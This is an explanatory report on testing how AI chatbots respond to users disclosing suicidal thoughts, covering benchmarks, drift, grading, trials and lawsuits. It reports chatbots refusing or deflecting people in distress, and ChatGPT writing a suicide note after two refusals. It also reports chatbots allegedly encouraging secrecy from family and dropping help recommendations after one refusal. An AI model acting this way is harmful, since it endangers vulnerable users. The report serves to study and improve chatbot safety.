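A company can add protections to its app, such as hidden instructions to the model (a *system prompt*), filters that block certain answers and fixed crisis messages. The API has fewer of these protections because companies expect developers to add their own. Cantor and colleagues used no system prompt in the API tests, so products with some safeguards probably fall between the two sets of results. A developer who adds no safeguards could release a children's game whose characters answer questions about suicide much less cautiously than the same model does in its maker's own app.

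The app results are the relevant ones for ChatGPT's weekly users, but they are not quite what a regular user would see. The researchers turned off memory and personalization where they could, which kept one try from influencing the next, but someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may well have both turned on.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which layer causes a difference. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their chat apps, but OpenAI and Meta do not.

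### When the user turns down help

The RAND test ended after one answer, but Nepal and colleagues tested longer conversations. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations between a simulated user and 17 chatbots. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused outside help for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times, and finally changed the subject to medieval history.

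The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, so a test that stopped there would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. But Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 out of a possible ten refusals by the user, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

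Which chatbot received the disclosure mattered more than how urgent the disclosure was. On average, chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intent to act than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. But the odds that they returned to the recommendation after the change of subject were about ten times as high if the user had expressed intent.

Persistence by itself is a poor measure of quality. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent, asked in 90.7%. Once the user had refused outside help, the four Claude models rarely recommended it, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply. Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They also ran their tests through an API without system prompts, so the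 apps may behave differently.

### Drift over long conversations

*Drift* is a gradual change in a chatbot's answers as a conversation gets longer. A chatbot might refuse a request at first and grant it thirty messages later, or slowly begin to echo a user's hopelessness. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests miss drift because they are short and grade only the last reply. Many multi-turn tests stop at five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

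A model's answers can get measurably worse over a long conversation. In OpenAI's 40-turn test of requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable, according to Morrin and colleagues. OpenAI estimated that its updated models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

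The company mpathic tested chatbots with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases. A test that uses only explicit disclosures would therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

Morrin and colleagues propose grading every turn of a conversation to show when it starts to go wrong. This may be difficult. When clinicians tried it for a benchmark called DistressBench, they agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance.

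### Scoring what a good answer should contain

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer gives the support that a situation calls for. It tests 25 models on 718 simulated conversations. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. They also revised an AI-drafted list of criteria for each conversation, added many of their own, and weighted each criterion by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of criteria that its final reply meets.

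The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Clinicians who could see the criteria wrote reference answers that scored 98.7%. Models did much better at avoiding harm than at offering help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those for practical resources and 46.0% of those for de-escalation.

The models often recognized a crisis without doing everything the clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about resources. In a sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%, but in 8% it offered nothing adequate to the risk.

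DistressBench is probably the study behind a TIME article from the same month, Nix (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. The article's subtitle says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources." If the subtitle refers to DistressBench, it overstates the result, since most of the failures involved incomplete or generic guidance.

A test that checks only for harmful content can miss serious failures, because it counts every blank reply as a success. One model in the study returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, probably because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide.

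VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is a similar framework that scores whether a chatbot recognizes risk and directs the user to human help. Clinicians design the simulated users, and the same scoring guide applies to every conversation. This makes scores easier to compare across situations, but separate criteria for each conversation can capture details that a general guide would miss. Rein and colleagues note that a separate study, by a team that included several VERA-MH developers, also found that models were better at recognizing a crisis than at acting on it.

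### How scores can reward the wrong things

A benchmark can reward a model for including hotline text whether or not the text suits the person. Nearly every chatbot now gives a crisis line when a user explicitly discloses suicidal thoughts, so checking for one no longer separates good answers from mediocre ones. A grader should also check that the number is real and that the line serves the user's country and offers the kind of help the person needs.

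Long replies have an advantage too, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply in DistressBench was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. A simple adjustment for length moved the model from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 700 words.

Some criteria may not reflect clinical priorities. Every DistressBench conversation has a criterion for safety disclaimers because the AI that drafted the criteria had instructions to include one. The median model met only 8.3% of these disclaimer criteria, which lowered its overall score.

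### Checking the grader

People can apply a simple label consistently. In the RAND study, two trained raters agreed on 97.3% of 300 answers, and the AI classifier matched the human labels on 96.3%. Agreement was lowest for high-risk questions, at 90%. The classifier also received each question's risk grade, which could have influenced how it labeled borderline answers.

Experts disagree more about whether an answer is good. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on answers about suicide and other mental health topics 71% to 77% of the time. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In DistressBench, pairs of clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they graded final replies, but only about 0.03 when they tried to identify the turns where a conversation had gone wrong. The panel of three AI graders agreed with individual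 clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with each other, at 0.73. A majority vote smooths out individual errors, so this higher agreement doesn't mean the panel is more expert.

Tests of the same two models can produce opposite results. OpenAI reported that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from its updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's answers and 43% of GPT-4o's, according to DIGIT.

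The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-5, and the campaign group's prompts also covered eating disorders and substance abuse. The group used only 120 prompts per model, few enough that a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in six if the answers were independent. Neither result establishes which model was safer for a typical user in crisis.

### Why a model may refuse someone who needs help

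Refusals may be partly a side effect of training that teaches models to reject dangerous requests. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Most of the models rarely refused, but Phi-4-mini refused, deflected or failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 9.5% to 19%.

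To look for a cause, the researchers recorded the models' internal activity as they processed ordinary harmful requests and harmless ones, none of them about suicide. Each recording is a list of numbers. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a *refusal direction*, a pattern of activity associated with refusing. They then measured how strongly each suicidal post activated this pattern.

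In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern predicted which posts the model would refuse. In a random pair of one refused and one answered post, the refused post activated the pattern more strongly 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the models use some of the same mechanisms to reject a harmful request and to turn away a person in distress.

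Suppressing the pattern made refusals much rarer, but the share of answers with at least one flagged problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information, rose in five of six comparisons. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts also reduced refusals, but on the Reddit posts it increased flagged problems in four of the eight models.

Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They told the model how to acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and connect the person with support. They significantly reduced flagged problems in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the instructions and the label, 1.9% to 3.3% of answers to the Reddit posts had a flagged problem, compared with 17.8% to 63.9% with neither.

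Some of this gain may arise because the instructions closely match the grading criteria. Also, the experiments on refusal used two small models, so the leading chatbots may work differently. Even so, the result suggests that a company could substantially change a chatbot's response style by editing its instructions, without retraining the model.

### OpenAI's own scores

In 2025, OpenAI reported a 91% compliance rate for its updated GPT-5, up from 77% for the previous version. In later reports, the company instead measures the share of answers that do not violate its safety policies, which could include unhelpful answers.

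OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, gives self-harm scores for six versions of ChatGPT's models. One test grades the final answer in difficult conversations based on real ones. The other grades every answer in long conversations with a simulated user who tries to make the model fail.

| Model | Final answers without a violation | All answers in simulated conversations without a violation |
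|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The share of answers without violations fell from 96.7% for the June update to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. The share of violating answers therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. At the higher rate, a simulated conversation with 20 answers would contain about two violations on average.

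As in 2025, OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these are not the rates ordinary users see. It also tested the models without the app's additional safeguards. When it tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. That test is closer to ordinary use, but conversations about self-harm are rare, so a small increase could go unnoticed. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed.

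OpenAI's October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers a newer generation of models than the August figures do. It adds a test called MentalHealthBench.

### From test prompts to real conversations

To estimate how often users receive a bad answer, a tester has to multiply the failure rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share of real traffic, then add the results.

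Suppose that 90% of conversations about suicide are disclosures with no request for method information, 9% contain an ambiguous request and 1% contain an explicit one. If the chatbot fails in 1% of the plain disclosures, 5% of the conversations with ambiguous requests and 20% of those with explicit ones, its overall failure rate is 0.90% + 0.45% + 0.20%, or 1.55%. Weighting the three kinds equally would give 8.7%. More than half of the failures would come from plain disclosures, which a test containing only requests for dangerous information would miss.

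The tester may also want to count some failures more heavily, since giving someone information about suicide methods is worse than leaving out a crisis line's number. Outside researchers can set these weights with clinicians, but they usually need the company to tell them how common each kind of conversation is.

### Models change after the test

An earlier RAND study put the same 30 questions to models from October 2024. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT responded directly to high-risk questions 78% of the time, and none of the three chatbots tested responded directly to very-high-risk questions. Through the API in March 2026, ChatGPT's rate for high-risk questions had fallen to 61%, but Claude's rate for very-high-risk questions had risen from zero to 48%.

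Newer versions are not always safer in other respects either. Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped recommending outside help sooner. For the two OpenAI chatbots, average persistence fell by about half.

Seven months passed between the second RAND test and its publication, and companies can update their apps without notice in that time. Testers should therefore record the exact model, date and form of access, and repeat the test after every major update. They should also keep some prompts secret, because a company could otherwise train its model to do well on them. Rein and colleagues keep half of their 718 conversations private for this reason.

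## Measuring what the conversations do to users

Tests of a chatbot's answers show what users would read, but not how they feel or what they do afterwards. The evidence on users ranges from surveys to randomized trials, which, unlike surveys, can separate cause from effect. So far, the trials have mostly left out the people at greatest risk of suicide.

### Surveys of users

People who use AI every day report somewhat more symptoms of depression than people who never use it. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in spring 2025 with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Of those who used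 AI daily or more often, 32.0% had at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else.

This pattern could come from *reverse causation*, in which depression leads people to use AI. In the same data, about 12.5% of people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with about 9.6% of others. If depressed people are just slightly more likely to turn to AI, that could explain the whole association without AI affecting anyone's mood. Something else, such as losing a job, could also cause both depression and AI use. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit all of these explanations equally well.

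The survey also asked about AI in general, so it counted people who draft emails with AI the same as people who confide in it. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and overall AI use. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the link was stronger for writing assistance and programming. Debugging code with AI is unlikely to be worse for someone's mood than relying on a chatbot for company, so these correlations probably reflect which people use AI for each purpose.

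In a survey of 3,466 American teenagers that asked more directly about harm, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. The review describes this as a share of all the teenagers, but *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) presents the survey's harm figures as shares of chatbot users. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had ever used a chatbot, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. If the 14.7% refers to users, about 9% of all the teenagers reported such encouragement.

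Either figure would be alarming if accurate, but both depend on memory and interpretation. One teenager might count a chatbot's dark role play as encouragement, while another might not count a reply that agreed life was hopeless. People who feel worse when they answer may also remember past conversations as worse. Thirteen-year-olds reported more of these experiences than older teenagers, perhaps because they are more exposed or because they understood the questions differently. Researchers could check the answers by asking some participants to share the conversations they had in mind.

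Reports of benefit have the same weakness. *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (AJMC, 2026) reports that an estimated 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had sought mental health advice from a chatbot by 2025, and that 91.7% of them found it helpful. The article notes that the high rating may partly reflect sycophancy.

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the students can't know what would have happened without Replika. The survey also could not include anyone who had died, and it probably missed many people who stopped using the app after a bad experience.

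### Studies that follow users over time

Following the same people over time shows which change came first. The review of adolescent research describes a study in which Chinese teenagers' anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later declines in mental health. We would expect this pattern if poor mental health led to dependence, rather than the reverse. However, the study measured dependence on AI in general, not what a chatbot tells someone who is thinking about suicide.

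In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 299 US adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they began using Ash, a chatbot trained for mental health support. After ten weeks, their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, or roughly four to five points on the PHQ-9, and the improvement remained after a year.

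The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement Ash caused. It also counted only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, which left out those who tried Ash and quickly gave up. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Hull and colleagues argue that participants improved more than control groups in other studies usually do, but those groups consisted of different people, recruited in different ways. In the second half of the year, the median participant sent no messages in a typical week, so continued use of Ash can't explain why most people's gains lasted. Improvement also varied a good deal around the average, and 57.2% of participants followed a course that the researchers classed as non-responding.

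The pilot provides limited evidence about safety in a crisis. Automatic filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed all of those users to appropriate help. The clinicians found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. That result is still compatible with missed crises in up to about 0.25% of all sessions, which would be about 19 sessions, or one crisis in five. The study also excluded people who reported active suicidal thoughts with a method, a plan or intent, so the pilot tested the filters on few of the hardest cases.

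### Randomized trials

A randomized trial rules out reverse causation because it assigns people to the chatbot at random. Such trials are now fairly common. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* pools 29 of them, published between 2016 and 2026, but it covers depression and anxiety, not suicide. Three recent trials of chatbots that generate their own replies also focus on depression and anxiety.

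| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Main result | People at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems | Waiting list | Symptoms improved | Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts |
| Kai (2026) | 995 distressed university students | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety about 2.2 points lower than in either group | A human team was on call at all hours |
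| ChatMind and ChatGPT (2026) | 147 adults | No chatbot | Depression lower by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations | The trial excluded people in psychiatric treatment |

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) compared Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, with a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the number of participants as 106, but that counts only the people who used the chatbot. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who know they are waiting get no attention and have no reason to expect improvement.

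The Kai trial also compared the chatbot with human help. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports improvements in anxiety, depression, well-being and life satisfaction. After 12 weeks, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with the chatbot than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than in the control group, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. These differences are almost equal, so group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes it a weak benchmark. Kai also alerts human staff when it detects acute distress, according to a release on EurekAlert!, so the trial tested a chatbot with human backup.

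The third trial comes closest to comparing response styles. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned people to use a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9, but neither did so significantly on a second depression scale. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

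ChatMind and ChatGPT had nearly the same effect. But with 44 and 60 people in the two groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.55 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the pooled effect of coping stories on suicidal thoughts. The trial therefore leaves open whether a specialized style works better than a general one.

None of the three studies reports suicidal ideation as a main result. Researchers could partly fill this gap with data they already have, because the last question of the PHQ-9 asks how often a person has thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The Kuta, Hull and Perlis teams all used the questionnaire but reported total scores. Separate results for that question would be a crude measure, since it combines suicidal thoughts with thoughts of self-harm, but publishing them would take almost no work.

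Other trials have excluded people because of suicide risk itself. A 2023 trial of the chatbot Woebot excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. This protects participants, but researchers then learn little about the users for whom a response style matters most.

Two app trials show that researchers can include people at high risk of suicide if clinicians are involved. In a 2021 pilot trial, Dimeff and colleagues gave suicidal patients in emergency departments an app called Jaspr Health, and the patients became less agitated. A trial of OTX-202, a therapy app, recruited people who were in psychiatric hospitals because of acute suicide risk. Among those who had attempted suicide before, the app reduced attempts after discharge. Both apps follow a clinical program much more closely than a general chatbot does, so their results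 do not carry over to ChatGPT.

### How a developer could randomize response styles

A company that runs a chatbot could compare two styles of reply to users who disclose suicidal thoughts. When its system first detects a disclosure, it would randomly assign that user to one of the styles before the chatbot replies. The two groups would then differ only by chance. If the company instead randomized all users and compared those who later mentioned suicide, a style that made people more willing to confide would look harmful because its group would include more users in distress.

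Each user should get the same chatbot style for the whole trial, because what the chatbot says on Monday can affect how the person feels on Thursday. The analysis should count everyone in the group they started in, even if they stop using the chatbot. Otherwise a style that drove away the most distressed people would appear to make users healthier.

Researchers have already randomized how ChatGPT behaves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which paired text or one of two voice modes with one of three kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not suicidal thoughts.

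*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, among the trial's 981 participants, those who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. People assigned to personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones. Both comparisons adjust for how much people used the chatbot. Because amount of use may depend on the version people were assigned, this adjustment can undo part of the randomization. A trial of response styles should report the unadjusted difference first.

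### Outcomes short of death

Deaths are rare, so a trial would also need outcomes that change sooner and more often. Each of the obvious candidates can mislead.

*Ideation scores* come from a short questionnaire that users receive a week or a month later. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs answers from about 1,600 people in each group. A large company could recruit that many quickly, but people in crisis may be the least likely to answer, and a style that makes users like the chatbot may get more replies. Ideation scores can also miss a real benefit. In the pooled studies of safety plans, suicidal behavior fell substantially, but suicidal thoughts did not fall significantly.

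*Contact with help* includes calling a crisis line, seeing a clinician or telling a friend. The company can record whether someone taps a phone number, but not whether the call connected or helped. A trial needs about 14,700 people per group to detect a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who contact someone.

*Return in crisis* means the user discloses suicidal thoughts again. The company can measure this for every user without a questionnaire, but it is the hardest of these outcomes to interpret. Someone who returns may be getting worse, or may be alive and willing to talk, while a user who stays away may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

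Suicide attempts are closer to suicide deaths than suicidal thoughts are. In the 2024 US survey, about one adult attempted suicide for every six or seven who seriously thought about it. If 15% of a trial's participants would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, about 8,500 people per group would be enough to detect a 10% relative reduction. Researchers would have to ask participants about attempts or obtain hospital records. A conversational style could also reduce attempts without reducing the most lethal ones.

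### Ethical limits

No trial should assign people to a style that experts have good reason to think is dangerous, such as giving information about suicide methods or agreeing that life is hopeless. Randomization is defensible when both styles meet a minimum standard and experts disagree about which is better. They disagree, for example, about how long a chatbot should keep recommending outside help after a user declines it. Both groups should get crisis line numbers, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial early if one group does worse.

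Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is in a poor position to decide whether to join a trial. A company could ask for consent in advance, when users are not in crisis, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Companies already change response styles for everyone without asking. A trial exposes fewer people to the new style and measures its effects, but users may still object to an experiment on their most private conversations.

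Human backup makes a trial safer. The Therabot and Kai trials both had staff who could step in. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a protocol in which a chatbot screens for suicide risk and clinicians respond, and notes that research on such oversight remains limited. Backup also changes what the trial measures. If a clinician phones everyone at high risk, the two groups may do equally well even though one style would be worse without those calls. A company that offers no backup to ordinary users could then be wrongly reassured by the result.

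### How many people a trial of deaths would need

The size of a trial depends on how often people die and how large a difference it has to find. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each, *n*:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that a person in each group dies by suicide during the trial. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the styles are equally safe, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

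Suppose that users who disclose suicidal thoughts die by suicide at a yearly rate of 100 per 100,000, and that the better style lowers this by 10%. Then *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.0009. The expression in square brackets is about 0.0019, and 7.85 times that is 0.0149. The difference between the probabilities is 0.0001, and its square is 0.00000001. Dividing 0.0149 by this square shows that each group would need about 1.5 million people, followed for a year.

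The rate of 100 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the death rate among these users. The rate of 14 is roughly the suicide rate of the whole US population. The rate of 345 is based on one suicide for every 290 adults with serious thoughts of suicide.

| Yearly deaths per 100,000 | Reduction to detect | People per group | Deaths in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 10% | 430,000 | 2,800 |
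| 100 | 20% | 350,000 | 640 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 million | 2,800 |
| 100 | 5% | 6.1 million | 11,900 |
| 14 | 10% | 10.65 million | 2,800 |

A study's ability to detect a change in suicide rates depends on how many deaths it records. Whatever the underlying rate, detecting a 10% reduction takes 2,800 suicides, or nearly 6% of a year's suicides in the United States. Including people at low risk adds many participants but few deaths. Following everyone for two years would roughly halve the number of participants needed, as long as the death rate and the effect of the style stayed the same.

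Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people the trial needs. This is a serious practical problem, because many users would talk about suicide only once, and others would also use a different chatbot. If the better style lowered risk by 10% but only half the participants assigned to it were exposed to it, risk would differ between the groups by about 5%, and each group would need 6.1 million people.

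The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that a study of a given size would probably find. With 500,000 people per group and a rate of 100 per 100,000, it is about 17% of that rate. A smaller trial that found no effect would rule out only very large effects.

### Linking users to death records

Even with enough participants, the company would not know which of them had died. It knows which style each person received, but a user who dies stops writing, as do many who recover or lose interest. Death registries record who died and how, but not what a chatbot had said to them. Nobody can calculate a death rate for either style without linking the two sets of records.

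In the United States, the natural source of data on deaths is the National Death Index, a federal database that researchers use to find out whether study participants have died and from what cause. To search it, they need details such as a full name, date of birth or Social Security number. A chatbot account may contain only an email address, and some people use chatbots without an account. The company would have to ask participants for identifying details, which could discourage people from taking part if they fear what would happen if others learned about their suicidal thoughts.

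Much current research deliberately avoids collecting identifying details. In their survey of people who used AI for emotional support, Varadarajan and colleagues gave everyone a crisis line number, let them leave at any time and kept no identifying information. These were sensible protections, but without identifying information nobody can find out which participants later died by suicide.

A trusted research agency could reduce the risk to privacy by searching the death records for the company. The company would send the agency each participant's identifying details and assigned group, but no conversations. The agency would return only the number of suicides in each group, so the company would not learn who had died. The agency would still hold a list of people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts, and would need strong legal protection against demands for it from insurers, employers or the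 police.

Imperfect matching also reduces statistical power. If the agency found only 80% of the deaths in each group, the trial would need about 25% more participants. Matching is easier in countries such as Denmark, where every resident has an identity number. But Denmark has only about 600 suicides a year, so even if every one occurred among participants, a trial there would take nearly five years to reach 2,800.

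## What individual deaths can show

Nobody has linked chatbot users to death records, so most of what the public knows about suicides among them comes from families, journalists and lawsuits. These accounts can show in detail what a chatbot told one person, but they are much weaker evidence about whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

### Why some users would die whatever the AI did

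If hundreds of millions of people use a product, some of them will die by suicide even if the product has no effect on them. Sam Altman's rough estimate for ChatGPT is about 1,500 people a week, according to Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?*. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that around 10% of those people talk to ChatGPT.

Both inputs are plausible. WHO's total of 727,000 deaths in 2021 is about 14,000 a week, and 800 million weekly users are about 10% of the world's population. But the estimate also assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and nobody has measured their rate. The result would be 750 a week if their rate were half the average, and 2,250 if it were 50% above average.

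The estimate of 1,500 weekly suicides among ChatGPT users includes people who used it only for recipes or homework. It doesn't measure how many of them told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, or how many deaths ChatGPT caused or prevented. If ChatGPT prevented 10% of the suicides that would otherwise occur among its users, about 1,350 users would still die by suicide each week, compared with about 1,650 if it increased suicides by 10%.

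Some deaths will also follow soon after a conversation about suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT in a given week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies that estimate to 900 million users and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. If these people die by suicide at a yearly rate of 100 per 100,000, about 26 of them would die within a week of such a conversation, even if ChatGPT's answers made no difference. At 345 per 100,000, the approximate US rate for adults with serious thoughts of suicide, about 90 would.

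### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked in public health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. She had been anxious and depressed, had slept badly, had physical health problems and was looking for a job. She lived with her parents and saw a therapist, but none of them knew she was suicidal. Months later, a friend found her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR.

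Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT as a personal assistant, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her for sharing them and gave her a long list of steps, including professional help, a safety plan and the 988 Lifeline. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked.

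NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who recommends sharing survivors' accounts. Whiteside said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had set them off. She also said ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. A test that checked only for a crisis line number would have missed both problems.

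Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have told the people around her more and "might be alive today." That is possible, but no one can confirm it from the log, because Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts from everyone without ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses. In May 2026 it added an optional feature that can alert a person the user chose in advance. The family decided not to sue.

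### Adam Raine and the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. It alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and deepened his hopelessness when a trusted person might have encouraged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

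Court records cited by PolitiFact show that ChatGPT told Adam it had seen sides of him that his brother had not, and that it was still his friend. These replies resemble the styles that encourage secrecy and replace human contact.

Other evidence from the log is harder to interpret. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, reports in a summary reposted on Learning Ecosystems that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam mentioned it 213 times. But ChatGPT often writes long replies, which can raise its count, and a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The count does not show how many of ChatGPT's mentions were harmful.

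On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer to the court that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help often and still give dangerous replies.

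In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the case with 11 other suits, although the Raines objected. By December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expect at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

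Some of the suits were brought by living people who say that ChatGPT led them into delusions, so the number of suits is not the number of deaths. A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to OpenAI. The answer will affect who can win damages, but it won't show whether ChatGPT raised anyone's risk of suicide.

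One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas without being asked and romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

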